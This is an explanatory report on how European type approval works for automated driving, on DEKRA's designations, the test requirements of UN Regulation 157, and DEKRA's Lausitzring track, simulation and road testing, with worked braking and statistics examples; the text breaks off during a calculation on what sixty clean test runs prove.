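# DEKRA's testing and type-approval work on automated driving and its AI components

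## How vehicles are approved in Europe and what DEKRA is appointed to test

DEKRA, founded in 1925, is a German testing, inspection and certification company whose most important business is vehicles. Its founding purpose was to keep traffic safe while mobility developed rapidly, according to the company presentation *Wer fährt die Zukunft?* (Geil, 2026). At the end of 2025 it had 48,155 employees and a presence in 60 countries, and DEKRA (2026) put the year's revenue at 4.4 billion euros, up 3.4%. Most people who deal with DEKRA do so at a routine inspection of a car already on the road. Geil reports more than 32 million vehicle inspections in 2025, while DEKRA elsewhere gives around 34 million a year. Automated driving falls under separate work by a subsidiary, DEKRA Automobil GmbH, which tests new designs before they go on sale. It does so because a manufacturer in Europe cannot sell a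 new model until a state authority has approved it, and the authority needs test reports it can trust.

### From application to approval

A manufacturer submits a vehicle design, called the "type", and one approval covers every vehicle built to that design. This process is called type approval, or homologation. Two sets of rules apply. UN Regulations, which governments negotiate in Geneva under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), mostly cover one system or property each, such as steering, braking or noise. EU Regulation 2018/858 is the framework for approving the vehicle as a whole.

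The process starts when the manufacturer applies to an approval authority, which in Germany is the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA). Then somebody has to test the vehicle. The authority may do this itself, but it can also designate outside organisations, called technical services. Finland's approval authority sorts their work into four categories in Traficom's *Designated technical services*:

- A: running tests, in the service's own facilities or someone else's.
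- B: supervising tests in the facilities of the manufacturer or a third party.
- C: checking the manufacturer's quality control, so that the factory keeps building what the authority approved.
- D: checking samples from production.

A carmaker's own laboratory can be the technical service only where the relevant regulation explicitly allows it. Otherwise, according to the KBA's *Questions & answers*, the carmaker can have the tests done in its own laboratory while a designated technical service supervises them and writes the report.

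Formally, the technical service reports and the authority decides. But regulations leave room for interpretation, so the technical service also has to work out what a clause means for the particular car it is testing. According to UNECE's *ECE/TRANS/WP.29/1059*, authorities "bear the ultimate responsibility" while technical services "make daily interpretations of Regulation texts". These interpretations hardly matter for a mature subject like mirrors, but they could matter a good deal for a system that drives the car, because there are few precedents to go on.

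When an authority grants an approval under a UN Regulation, the other countries that apply that Regulation accept it, so a manufacturer can go to one authority and sell in many countries. This reciprocal recognition is a main purpose of the UN's 1958 Agreement. The Agreement's full title, as printed in the Dutch gazette Officiële bekendmakingen, begins *Agreement concerning the Adoption of Harmonized Technical United Nations Regulations* and includes the conditions for recognising approvals.

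A technical service's appointment by one authority does not automatically apply to others. In its approval procedure, the KBA considers only test reports from bodies it has designated itself, and other authorities keep their own lists. Whether DEKRA is a technical service therefore depends on the authority and the regulation.

Accreditation is separate from designation. DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, certifies that a laboratory is competent to run named tests. The KBA then decides whether to designate the laboratory for approval work, and accreditation alone does not suffice. The KBA can treat accreditation as evidence and check the rest itself, including test procedures the accreditation does not cover, so a designation can be wider than the accreditation. A body without an accreditation certificate can also apply, in which case the KBA carries out the whole assessment, according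 to its *Types of procedures*. After designating a service, the KBA notifies the European Commission, the UNECE secretariat or both, and publishes the service's name on its website, as its *Designation of technical services* explains.

### Who is driving, and which rules apply

The SAE J3016 standard ranks driving automation in numbered levels, and the important distinction for approval is between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 2 system can steer while accelerating or braking, but the human remains responsible and must supervise it throughout. UN Regulation 171 covers such systems under the name driver control assistance. Its text on EUR-Lex describes them as supporting the driver, not replacing them.

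At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task under defined conditions. The human may stop watching the road but must take over when the system signals. At Level 4 nobody has to take over, because the vehicle reaches a safe state by itself within its approved conditions.

Testing a Level 3 system differs from testing a Level 2 system more than the numbering suggests. The driver of a Level 2 vehicle is supposed to notice if the system misses a stationary lorry, but at Level 3 there may be no one watching the road. A Level 3 test therefore mostly cannot rely on the driver as a backup, as a Level 2 test can.

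Each level has its own rules, which Herde (2025) lays out in a slide for TÜV SÜD, another large German testing company:

- Level 2 falls under UN Regulation 79, on steering, and Regulation 171.
- Level 3 falls under UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping systems (ALKS) for motorways. In its introduction, which Lexploria reproduces, the drafters call it "the first regulatory step for an automated driving system".
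- Level 4 has two routes. One is European, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The other is national, under a German ordinance, the AFGBV, for vehicles that drive themselves in defined operating areas.

The KBA is the German authority for both Level 4 approval routes (KBA, *Automated / Fully Automated Driving*), and on both it examines the manufacturer as well as the vehicle. Before granting European approval, it must have a certificate of compliance for the manufacturer's safety management system (KBA, *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*). For national approval, it requires an assessment of the manufacturer's production controls with an extra module on fully automated driving (KBA, *National type approval for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*).

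The European route was at first limited to small series. A 2026 amendment has started to lift that limit for automated valet parking, according to *EU ADS Type Approval* (2026), a reference page on a personal website.

### Testing for the manufacturer and testing for the authority

DEKRA's *Vehicle Homologation* page lists tests against UN and EU rules and tests against the vehicle manufacturer's own requirements. The two services look much alike to someone watching at the track. DEKRA is also an accredited laboratory for Euro NCAP, the consumer safety-rating programme.

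In development testing, the manufacturer decides what to test, what result is good enough and who sees it. In approval testing, the regulation sets the requirements and the report goes into the authority's procedure. Both kinds of test could involve the same car, track and engineers, so the statement "DEKRA tested the system" conveys little unless the reader knows which kind it was.

A third possibility is a permit for road trials. Under the AFGBV, the KBA issues these permits for vehicles with automated functions that are still being tested, on application by the vehicle's owner. The KBA's *Testing approval* describes this as a separate procedure. The permit allows the vehicle to be tested on the road but does not establish that its type meets the requirements for sale.

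DEKRA also distinguishes between development and approval. When the KBA extended DEKRA's appointment in August 2021, the company's head of cyber security, Thomas Thurner, said in its announcement that it could now work independently in the approval process as well as provide services during development (DEKRA, 2021). In the same announcement, Guido Kutschera, who chaired the management board of DEKRA Automobil, spoke of offering customers "type approval". Strictly, DEKRA can offer the tests and the report but not the approval, which the authority grants or refuses.

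The manufacturer is DEKRA's customer in both kinds of work, so the commercial relationship continues during the approval test. The European system generally works this way. The safeguard is the designation, for which the authority has checked the service against standards for laboratories and inspection bodies and against its own rules. How much a reader should rely on that safeguard depends on which tests the designation covers.

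### What the records list for DEKRA

The most detailed official document is DAkkS's *Annex to the Partial Accreditation Certificate D-PL-11060-01-01*, dated 26 May 2023. Its 43 pages cover DEKRA Automobil's test centre at Klettwitz, in eastern Germany, and a second site at Neumünster, in the north. In it, DAkkS confirms that the laboratory meets the requirements for a category A technical service under Regulation 2018/858. Much of the list is unrelated to automation and covers items such as horns, seat belts, tractor mirrors and the strength of tow hooks.

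Several entries in the annex concern systems that help with steering, staying in lane or braking while a human drives. They include UN Regulation 79 on steering, Regulation 130 on lane departure warning, Regulation 139 on brake assist, and Regulations 131 and 152 on advanced emergency braking, with 152 covering cars and vans. The annex also lists two EU regulations, 347/2012 on emergency braking and 351/2012 on lane departure warning.

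Finland's authority, Traficom, published its own list for DEKRA two years later. The *Pätevyysalue / Kompetensområde / Scope of Competence*, updated on 14 May 2025, lists the same two sites and includes all of these regulations, each in category A. It also has a few that the German annex lacks, including Regulation 168 on emissions in real driving.

| UN Regulation | DAkkS, May 2023 | Traficom, May 2025 | DEKRA on its KBA appointment, August 2021 |
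|---|---|---|---|
| 79, steering | Listed | Listed | Not named |
| 130, lane departure warning | Listed | Listed | Not named |
| 131 and 152, emergency braking | Listed | Listed | Not named |
| 155, cyber security | Absent | Absent | Appointed |
| 156, software updates | Absent | Absent | Appointed |
| 157, automated lane keeping | Absent | Absent | Not named |
| 171, driver control assistance | Absent | Absent | Not named |

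The German annex also marks each test with letters for fields of competence, two of which seem relevant to automated driving. Field I is "Functional Safety/ System Assessments". Functional safety concerns whether a vehicle stays safe when its electronics fail, so this is probably the existing competence closest to what an assessor of an automated system needs. DAkkS assigns it to Regulations 79, 131 and 152. Regulation 130 has only field A, for vehicle dynamics, which makes sense for a system that only gives warnings.

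Field K is "Simulation, Virtual Methods, Alternative Calculations". None of the driver-assistance entries named above has it. It appears on the whole-vehicle entries, on electronic stability control, and on many simpler subjects such as the driver's field of view and the installation of lamps. Accreditation to calculate a field of view does not cover simulating motorway traffic around a self-driving car. The whole-vehicle entries have nearly every letter in the catalogue, so the K there does not show much about traffic simulation either.

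The absence of Regulation 157 from the two lists means little on its own. The lists also omit Regulations 155 and 156, yet DEKRA announced its KBA appointment for those in August 2021, almost two years before the date of the German annex. These facts can both be true because the KBA's rules allow a designation to cover procedures that the accreditation leaves out.

The subject matter may also be part of the reason. Regulations 155 and 156 require audits of the manufacturer's management systems every three years, and such audits don't fit well in a list of laboratory tests. The 43-page annex also doesn't cover DEKRA's whole accreditation. DAkkS has another annex for the same test centre with the same date, the 15-page *Anlage zur Teil-Akkreditierungsurkunde D-PL-11060-01-02* (2023). Regulation 171 took effect only in 2024, so no list from 2023 could have included it. The Finnish list could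 have, but it records only what Traficom has designated.

DEKRA's own statements suggest otherwise but don't prove it. Kutschera's offer in 2021 included approval work for "automated driving functions", which sounds like Regulation 157, already in force by then. But he named no regulation, and the phrase could loosely include lane keeping assistance under Regulation 79.

The statement on DEKRA's homologation page that it provides the "entire range of approval tests" is even weaker evidence, because it need not be literally true of what any one authority has appointed DEKRA to do. It is not true in Finland, where Traficom designates DEKRA for only the first part of Regulation 100 on electric vehicles, which covers the vehicle, and not for the part on the battery.

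The KBA's *Designation* (2026) for another testing organisation, GTÜ in Stuttgart, is an example of better evidence because it names each test procedure and its category. It is valid for five years from July 2026 and covers Regulations 79, 130 and 131 and whole passenger cars, but not Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping. An appointment for ordinary cars therefore does not imply one for automated lane keeping.

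Confirming whether the KBA has appointed DEKRA for Regulation 157 requires either DEKRA's certificate of this kind or its entry in the online tool where UNECE lists designated services. GlobalAutoRegs' *Status of the Agreement and of the annexed UN Regulations* (2025) identifies that tool as the place to look.

### TÜV SÜD and the British list

DEKRA's competitor TÜV SÜD is more specific in its press release *Autonomous driving*. It says the KBA had already designated it for Regulations 155, 156 and 157, and had now added fully automated vehicles under both Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 and the AFGBV. James (2023) reported the news in March 2023 in *German Federal Motor Authority (KBA) turns to TÜV SÜD for autonomous driving*. TÜV SÜD says its experts assess the manufacturer's safety management system and the vehicle's safety concept, carry out physical tests on proving grounds, and write the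 safety reports on which the KBA bases its decision.

This too is a company's account of itself, and the company has services to sell. Unlike DEKRA's 2021 announcement, it gives a regulation number for each claim, so anyone with access to the KBA's records can check it. It also suggests that Level 4 needs its own designation. The Dutch authority, RDW, likewise has a separate application procedure for technical services that want to carry out assessments under Regulation 2022/1426. An appointment to test whole cars, which DEKRA's accreditation would support, does not by itself show that a service may assess a Level 4 driving system.

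Britain has run its own approval scheme alongside the UN one since leaving the EU. *Technical Services*, from the British approval authority VCA, lists DEKRA among 26 organisations for the GB scheme, whose technical services became active on 1 July 2026. The subjects on offer include whole-vehicle approval, emergency braking and lane departure warning, but none is specific to automated driving.

Those subjects apply to the scheme as a whole, not to DEKRA in particular. The VCA advises manufacturers to ask each technical service which regulations and sites its designation covers. The VCA keeps a separate, much shorter list for UN Regulations, which includes TÜV SÜD, under "multiple subjects", but not DEKRA.

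## What UN Regulation 157 requires of a lane keeping system and its assessors

UN Regulation 157 sets out how an automated lane keeping system (ALKS), the Level 3 system for motorways, must behave and what evidence an authority needs before approving it. The current version, *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), is 101 pages long. About 60 of those pages cover assessment, which is largely the job of a technical service.

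### From switching on to standstill

The lane keeping system must be off whenever the engine starts, and only the driver can turn it on. It may activate only if the driver is wearing a seat belt and able to take over, a self-check has found no fault, and the weather and road are within the system's limits. Pedestrians and cyclists must be prohibited from the road, and a physical barrier must separate the two directions of traffic.

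Once active, the system keeps the vehicle in its lane, keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead and follows the country's traffic rules. It must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any operating speed, so the Regulation sets top speed according to sensor range. A system for 60 km/h needs a range of at least 46 metres ahead, and one for 130 km/h needs 150 metres.

The driver has to stay in the seat and able to respond. The system monitors signs of this, such as blinking or head movement, and needs at least two of them within the last 30 seconds. Without them it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds at most it requests a takeover. It also does so when it detects a fault, when the motorway exit is coming up, or when it meets something like roadworks or bad weather. The request follows a timetable:

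- At the start, the driver gets a visual signal plus a sound or vibration, and any film or game on the car's own display stops.
- After 4 seconds at the latest, the warning escalates and includes vibration.
- After 10 seconds at the earliest, if the driver has not responded, the system begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre. It switches on the hazard lights and brings the vehicle to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².

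At 130 km/h a vehicle covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds, and braking at 4 m/s² takes roughly another 160, so the system has to keep driving safely for quite some distance after it requests a takeover. It may start the manoeuvre at once only if there is a severe failure. A recorder logs the time of each activation, request and takeover, which helps investigators establish who was driving.

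### From 60 to 130 km/h

The original Regulation took effect on 22 January 2021 and covered only passenger cars at speeds up to 60 km/h, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021). The Dutch authority, RDW, describes an automated lane keeping system (ALKS) with these limits as primarily a traffic jam assistant.

A major revision, the "01 series of amendments", raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted it in June 2022 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022), and it has been in force since 4 January 2023. By then the Regulation also covered vans, lorries and buses. A system that goes faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during a minimum-risk manoeuvre, presumably because stopping in a fast lane is dangerous. Changing lanes to overtake is optional and requires sensors that cover the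 sides and rear.

WP.29 tightened the lane-change rules in June 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the system may now make ordinary lane changes only on roads where it can assess and handle the speed of vehicles approaching from behind. Heavy lorries and buses may change lanes only where the target lane has a speed limit for all vehicles. This matters in Germany, where parts of the motorway network have no such limit.

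Authorities may still grant approvals under the original version, although other countries no longer have to accept those first issued after 1 September 2023. A system approved to Regulation 157 can therefore be a traffic-jam system or one that drives at 130 km/h.

Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that BMW was the first manufacturer in Germany to gain approval for hands-off driving in the iX3 under Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems. A second major revision of the regulation followed in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

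### When another vehicle cuts in

Many of the duties in Regulation 157 are broad. For instance, the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", which leaves an assessor much to interpret. However, the regulation gives a formula for a vehicle that cuts in from the next lane.

It uses time to collision, which is the gap between the vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The relevant moment is when the intruding vehicle's front tyre crosses a line 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The system must avoid a crash if, at that moment:

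time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The two conditions are that the other vehicle holds a constant speed lower than the ALKS vehicle's, and that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

If the ALKS vehicle is travelling at 100 km/h and a car doing 64 km/h moves in front of it, the closing speed is 10 m/s. The threshold is then 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds, which is a gap of 11.8 metres. The formula allows for 0.35 seconds without braking, which takes 3.5 metres, and then braking at 6 m/s² until the speeds match, which takes the other 8.3.

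| Closing speed | Threshold time to collision | Equivalent gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 2.02 s | 40.3 m |

If the car in the example cuts in with a gap of only 9 metres, this rule does not require the system to avoid the crash. Under the Regulation, however, the system must not switch off or unreasonably change its control strategy, and it should reduce the risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could.

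### The skilled driver in Annex 3

Annex 3 represents this human driver with two computer models. They separate preventable from unpreventable cases in three kinds of dangerous situation: a vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane, or the vehicle ahead brakes hard.

One model driver, which can only brake, perceives a cut-in once the other vehicle has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking and a further 0.6 seconds to reach full braking, at about 7.6 m/s².

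The other model driver anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to it. Here the reaction time is 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking is 4 m/s² and the maximum is 6 m/s². If the ALKS vehicle is holding a steady speed and the closing speed is v, the model's critical check uses two gaps:

- comfortable braking is enough down to a gap of 0.75v + v²/8;
- maximum braking is necessary from a gap of 0.75v + v²/12 downwards.

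At 10 m/s, these distances are 20 and 15.8 metres, and the driver brakes progressively harder as the gap shrinks from the first to the second. A separate check starts gentler braking at longer distances, in case the other vehicle brakes hard. The software for this model is openly available, so a manufacturer and an assessor can run the same case and compare results.

The formula for maximum braking is the cut-in rule with 0.75 seconds in place of 0.35. The rule measures the gap once the other vehicle is already in the lane, but the model driver can react while it is still drifting across, so the difference does not mean that the Regulation requires the system to react 0.4 seconds faster than a skilled human. In the example, the gap 0.72 seconds earlier would have been about 19 metres, which is probably just enough for the human too.

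The driver models are guidance, and under the Regulation some systems should avoid crashes that a human could not. The models cover only reaction and braking. They leave out recognition errors, such as mistaking a white lorry for the sky, so they are not much help in judging whether a system recognises what is in front of it.

### What the technical service has to gather

The evidence comes from an audit, track tests and driving in traffic.

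**The audit (Annex 4)** examines the manufacturer's argument that the system is safe. The manufacturer must describe what the system does, what it senses, its limits and how it behaves when something goes wrong. The manufacturer may keep the most confidential analyses on its premises, where the assessor can inspect them. The assessor selects particular hazards and checks whether the reasoning holds and whether the manufacturer's own testing covered enough scenarios. The audit also covers the company's safety management, including how it monitors incidents after sale.

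The audit includes a physical test in which the assessor simulates a fault in at least one component to see whether the vehicle reacts as the documents describe. The assessor does not test several failures at once. Assessors need different skills for the audit than for a brake test. They must know ISO 26262, which covers failures of electronics, and ISO/PAS 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has failed, such as a missed detection.

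The audit can reveal hazards that are too rare or too dangerous to stage in a test, and it examines how the system works inside more closely than any other part of the assessment does. But it depends heavily on documents the manufacturer wrote, and assessors spot-check only some of them.

**The track tests (Annex 5)** show how the vehicle behaves in dangerous situations under repeatable conditions. The technical service performs or witnesses them. They include:

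- keeping the lane with another vehicle driving close alongside;
- stopping for a stationary car, motorcycle or pedestrian, including one that appears only when the vehicle ahead swerves away;
- following a vehicle that brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more;
- cut-ins at different speeds and distances;
- detecting other road users at the range the manufacturer has declared;
- not braking hard for something harmless, such as a manhole cover.

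The authority chooses the speeds, distances and curves, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune the system to a known test. Some of the tests must be difficult. If the authority uses the first driver model, "difficult" means that braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent the crash. "Unavoidable" means that even braking at 7.6 m/s² would not prevent it. The track tests are limited because everyone on the track follows a script and the pedestrians are dummies.

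**The public-road test (Annex 6)** follows the track tests. A system built for both heavy congestion and free-flowing traffic must operate for at least 5 hours in congestion and 10 hours in free-flowing traffic. Alternatively, testing can end after 16 hours if the vehicle has encountered every mandatory scenario, including speed limit changes, merging vehicles and stop-and-go traffic.

Such a drive can reveal braking for no reason, awkward merging and missed speed limits. Ideally it won't include an emergency, so it can't show much about how the system handles one. Tunnels, roadworks, toll stations and approaching emergency vehicles are only "recommended". If they don't come up, the manufacturer may supply results from its own tests, so the technical service may never see the system deal with roadworks.

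The drive also covers the traffic rules of only some of the countries where the car may be sold. The UK government found in its assessment of ALKS that the check on traffic rules relies on the audit, the manufacturer's declaration and a demonstration drive in the country of the test. For other countries, the evidence may therefore consist only of documents.

Simulation may support the audit, especially for scenarios that are hard to create on a track or road, but it cannot replace the physical tests. The manufacturer must show what the simulation is meant to cover, that it is valid for the scenario in question, and that its results correlate with physical tests. The authority may compare the simulated results with those from the track or road tests and ask for more tests where necessary. The regulation gives no figure for how closely the results must match, so the assessor must judge that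 too.

### What the Regulation leaves open for AI

Regulation 157 regulates how the whole vehicle behaves. It sets no accuracy threshold for a neural network, and a manufacturer can use any perception software. The closest it comes to a rule on AI errors is a clause that a single perception malfunction "should not induce hazardous event". The manufacturer must explain how the design ensures this and satisfy the technical service in the audit. If the system uses algorithms that continue to learn, the manufacturer must also document how the system processes data.

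There is a good case for this neutrality. A camera network that misses a car in one image may do no harm if it finds the car in the next, or if the radar has already found it. A network with a better average score could be worse on the road if its few errors all concern motorcycles at dusk. Any accuracy figure would also depend on the tester's choice of images, and one set in 2021 would probably be outdated by now. The industry favours neutrality too. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) praises the UN's newer rules on automated driving as technology-neutral, though CLEPA represents suppliers and helped to draft those rules.

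However, rare perception errors may never show up in a few track tests and 16 hours of driving, and they can have serious consequences. In the cut-in example, suppose a rare error makes the perception software take 0.2 seconds longer than the formula allows. With braking at 6 m/s², a near miss becomes a collision at about 5 m/s, or 18 km/h.

Varying speeds and distances is of limited help, because a network's errors may depend on what an object looks like. Standard dummies look much alike, so a system could stop for every one of them and still fail to recognise an overturned trailer. The authority may use other targets, including ones that are hard for radar to detect, but the minimum list does not require it to.

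The objection seems right about the tests, but whether it is right about the Regulation as a whole depends on the audit, where the hazards to consider explicitly include missed detections. The manufacturer must show that the system will not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario, but the Regulation does not specify how many kilometres or images would be enough. An accuracy threshold alone would not solve this, because errors that are rare on the road are usually rare in the test data too. The audit therefore depends heavily on the manufacturer's data and on whether the assessor knows enough about machine learning to challenge it.

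An informal UN group on AI is preparing guidance, which it plans to submit to WP.29 as a reference document in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Approvals so far

The KBA granted the first approval under Regulation 157 in December 2021, for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot (Autovista24, *Mercedes-Benz gains type approval for L3 autonomous system*, 2021). DEKRA covered it in its magazine. Geiger (2022), in *Learning to Run at Level 3*, noted that Mercedes-Benz was still the only manufacturer offering such a system in August 2022. No ALKS approval appears to name DEKRA publicly as the technical service. The official approval form has a field for the technical service and its report number, so the form for Drive Pilot should show who tested it.

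### The 2026 amendments and the general regulation

Several changes to Regulation 157 were under way in 2026, at different stages:

- **Overlap with the new general rules.** Under this amendment, Regulation 157 no longer applies to an ALKS that an authority has approved under the UN's general regulation on automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) shows it going to a vote in June 2026. WP.29's administrative committee adopted 92 related amendments that month, very probably including this one.
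- **Incident reports.** On 18 May 2026 the UK proposed that an authority share a manufacturer's report of a critical incident with other authorities within 14 days, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It is not clear whether WP.29 has adopted this.
- **Use in several countries.** In September 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles backed a requirement for manufacturers to explain how they identified each country's traffic rules and what testing they did for it. The approving authority would have to consult the other countries at least 30 days before granting approval. The working party also backed an update to the rules on safety management, and GlobalAutoRegs gives March 2027 as the date for the vote on both.

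The general regulation is a much larger change, covering fully driverless vehicles as well as those with a driver, and lorries, buses and some light vehicles as well as cars. WP.29 adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), and it will be Regulation 185. The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

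Like Regulation 157, the UN's global regulations on automated driving systems use a competent human driver as the benchmark. Evidence comes from simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and virtual tools must meet strict credibility criteria. Manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting performance after sale. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), published by the motoring federation FIA, the federation's Stefano Ammirati welcomed the rules but called them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

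Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected it to take effect within about a month of the June vote. But the United Nations (2026) issued the formal notice on 30 July, and governments have six months from then to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the Regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

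## What DEKRA's track, simulation and road tests can show

DEKRA's main site for testing automated driving is the Lausitzring, a race track on a former opencast coal mine at Klettwitz. DEKRA had run a technology centre next door since 2003 and took over the track on 1 November 2017. At the time, Robotics and Automation News reported that DEKRA was investing more than 30 million euros in a testing network in Europe and Asia, with the Lausitzring as a central part. The track and technology centre together cover about 550 hectares. DEKRA calls the combined site the largest independent test site of its kind in Europe ("independent" meaning not owned by a carmaker).

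The 2017 plan included two city routes, a country road and a motorway section on the old oval, most of it due in 2018. The city courses opened in June 2023, almost two years late, mainly because of the pandemic, according to DEKRA's *Automated and Connected* (2023). The country road was still only a possibility that year, as was a track with artificial weather. In January 2025 DEKRA had forest near the site cleared for another test track, but by August 2026 the project was on hold and the area had grown over again, according to Lausitzer Rundschau's *Dekra am Lausitzring* (2026).

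The city course has 80,000 m² of asphalt and about 300 metres of tram track. Geil says it includes junctions, roundabouts and merging lanes. Engineers can change the road markings and move the roadside objects, so one patch of asphalt can serve as several junctions.

To plan the layout, DEKRA and its partners, led by a Fraunhofer research institute in Dresden, studied accidents in and around German towns from 2013 to 2019. DEKRA says the course can reproduce more than 80% of these traffic scenarios. The figure refers to the shape of the roads, so it doesn't cover low sun or heavy rain. Human drivers were also at the wheel in almost all of these accidents. An automated system may fail in ways that people rarely do, such as braking hard for a shadow, and these records would contain few examples.

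### How a swarm test works

A swarm test surrounds the vehicle under test with several others that follow a script. Geiger (2021), in *Automated Driving*, describes the main equipment as a control centre, DEKRA's own 5G network and robots that drive the surrounding vehicles, which can include vans and lorries. For a van that cuts in on an automated car, a test would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers set the speeds, the gap and the moment when the van changes lane.
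2. They fit the van with a driving robot, which steers and controls the speed. Dummies on self-propelled platforms can stand in for pedestrians.
3. The control centre coordinates all the objects over the 5G network, while corrected satellite positioning keeps each one on its path. Delays matter here, because a vehicle at 100 km/h covers 2.8 metres in a tenth of a second.
4. The automated car drives into the scene and reacts by itself, and instruments record what it does.
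5. The engineers send everything back to the start and run the scene again, either unchanged or with one value altered.

Human drivers would struggle to stage the same scene identically twenty times. With robots, a developer can install new software, repeat the scene and attribute most of any difference to the software. In 2023, DEKRA said it would use up to twelve moving objects around the test vehicle.

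DEKRA describes the positioning as accurate to the centimetre. Driving Vision News' *DVN Report on DEKRA* (2025) cites Peter Röder, a department head at Klettwitz, who gives larger deviations of 5 to 10 centimetres for a car with a steering robot. His figure is for headlamp tests, so positioning may be more accurate in swarm tests.

A path error of 10 centimetres is acceptable for most purposes but not all. Regulation 157's cut-in rule applies to the gap at the moment the other vehicle's tyre crosses a line. If that vehicle is moving sideways at 1 m/s and the gap is closing at 10 m/s, a 10-centimetre error makes it cross the line a tenth of a second early or late, which leaves the gap a metre longer or shorter than planned. The threshold in that case is 11.8 metres, so in a test close to the limit the engineers need to use the measured gap rather than the programmed one.

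The robots also repeat only the movements. During an afternoon of testing, the sun moves and wet asphalt dries, which has little effect on a brake but may greatly affect what a camera records. Two runs with identical movements can therefore give the perception software different input.

### What DEKRA has published from the track

DEKRA has published few results. A caption in *Automated, but Safe!* (Gaul, 2023) mentions a demonstration involving an emergency brake assistant in a car turning at 15 km/h, but does not name the car or the obstacle or report whether the car stopped in time.

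Even a perfect result would provide little evidence about automated driving. An emergency brake assistant backs up a human driver, and a car braking at 6 m/s² needs only about 1.4 metres to stop from 15 km/h. At 130 km/h, the top speed under Regulation 157, the car has 75 times as much kinetic energy and needs about 109 metres to stop at the same braking rate.

Michael Hamm, who wrote the Driving Vision News report, was an outside witness to the headlamp tests. He rode in a robot-steered car and confirmed that the system works. However, the report is friendly to DEKRA, and Hamm was checking that the robot follows its path, which is much easier than driving in traffic.

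The most informative finding comes from the Lausitzring, where DEKRA and the Technical University of Dresden (TU Dresden) studied drivers who did something else while the car drove itself. Gaul reports that when the other task needed the same kind of visual attention as driving, the drivers found it very hard to notice the system's errors and react in time. Gaul gives no numbers, but the result is evidence that testers of Level 3 systems can't count on the driver as a backup.

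Customers normally control the results of development tests, so DEKRA may have done more testing than the short public record shows. That record leaves outsiders knowing much more about the equipment than about how any automated vehicle performed on it.

### Combining simulation, track and road

Uwe Burckhardt, who heads testing at the Lausitzring, told Gaul that endurance tests in real traffic would have to cover many millions of kilometres to give statistically reliable results. He said cameras and sensors also have to pass around 15,000 individual tests before they go into a production car. Running all these tests physically would cost too much, so developers simulate as many situations as they can.

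In the cut-in scenario, eight speeds for the automated car, ten closing speeds, ten gaps and five rates of sideways movement make 4,000 combinations. At ten minutes a run, testing them all on the track would take about 670 hours, without varying the weather or the colour of the van. A computer can simulate all of them, and the results show the boundary between the combinations that end in a crash and those that don't.

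The engineers then choose perhaps twenty combinations for the track. Most should lie close to that line, where a small error in the simulation would change the outcome. A few should come from the region where the simulation predicts no trouble, in case it is wrong there. If the real car brakes later than the simulated one, the engineers have to correct the simulation and rerun the 4,000 combinations.

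Unlike simulation and track tests, driving on public roads produces situations that nobody thought of, such as a mattress on the carriageway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. It does so slowly and in no particular order. Testers can then add each situation to the simulation as a new scenario, with its own range of speeds and distances. DEKRA sells services at all three stages. Geiger quotes Burckhardt as saying that these range from simulation and data collection, through repeatable tests on the proving ground, to endurance runs in public traffic.

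The most concrete detail DEKRA has disclosed about simulation is that it has a 3D model of the test site. It had the whole site laser-scanned, so developers can simulate a test on the same roads where they will later drive it. If the simulated and real cars behave differently, the shape of the road is unlikely to be the cause.

But a simulation of an automated car also has to reproduce what its sensors pick up, such as radar reflections from a wet crash barrier or glare in a camera, and this is probably harder than reproducing the shape of the road. Gaul and Geiger don't name the simulation software or describe how it models sensors, and they give no figures for how closely simulated runs have matched real ones. Burckhardt's remark that better-matched simulations give better results is true, but it doesn't show how well DEKRA's own simulations match real driving. Some of this evidence may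 be in the confidential files that manufacturers prepare for approval.

DEKRA also records data in thousands of precisely defined set-ups, and Geiger says developers use the data to improve their algorithms. If a manufacturer trained its perception software on recordings from the Lausitzring and then had it tested there, the dummies, road surface and background would already be in the training data, and the software might do better than it would on an unfamiliar street. There is no sign that this has happened in an approval test, but an assessor should ask where the training data came from.

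### What sixty clean runs prove

Suppose an automated car goes through the same cut-in 60 times and avoids the crash every time. If the true chance of failure in each run is p, the chance of 60 successes in a row is (1 − p)^60. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a streak would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

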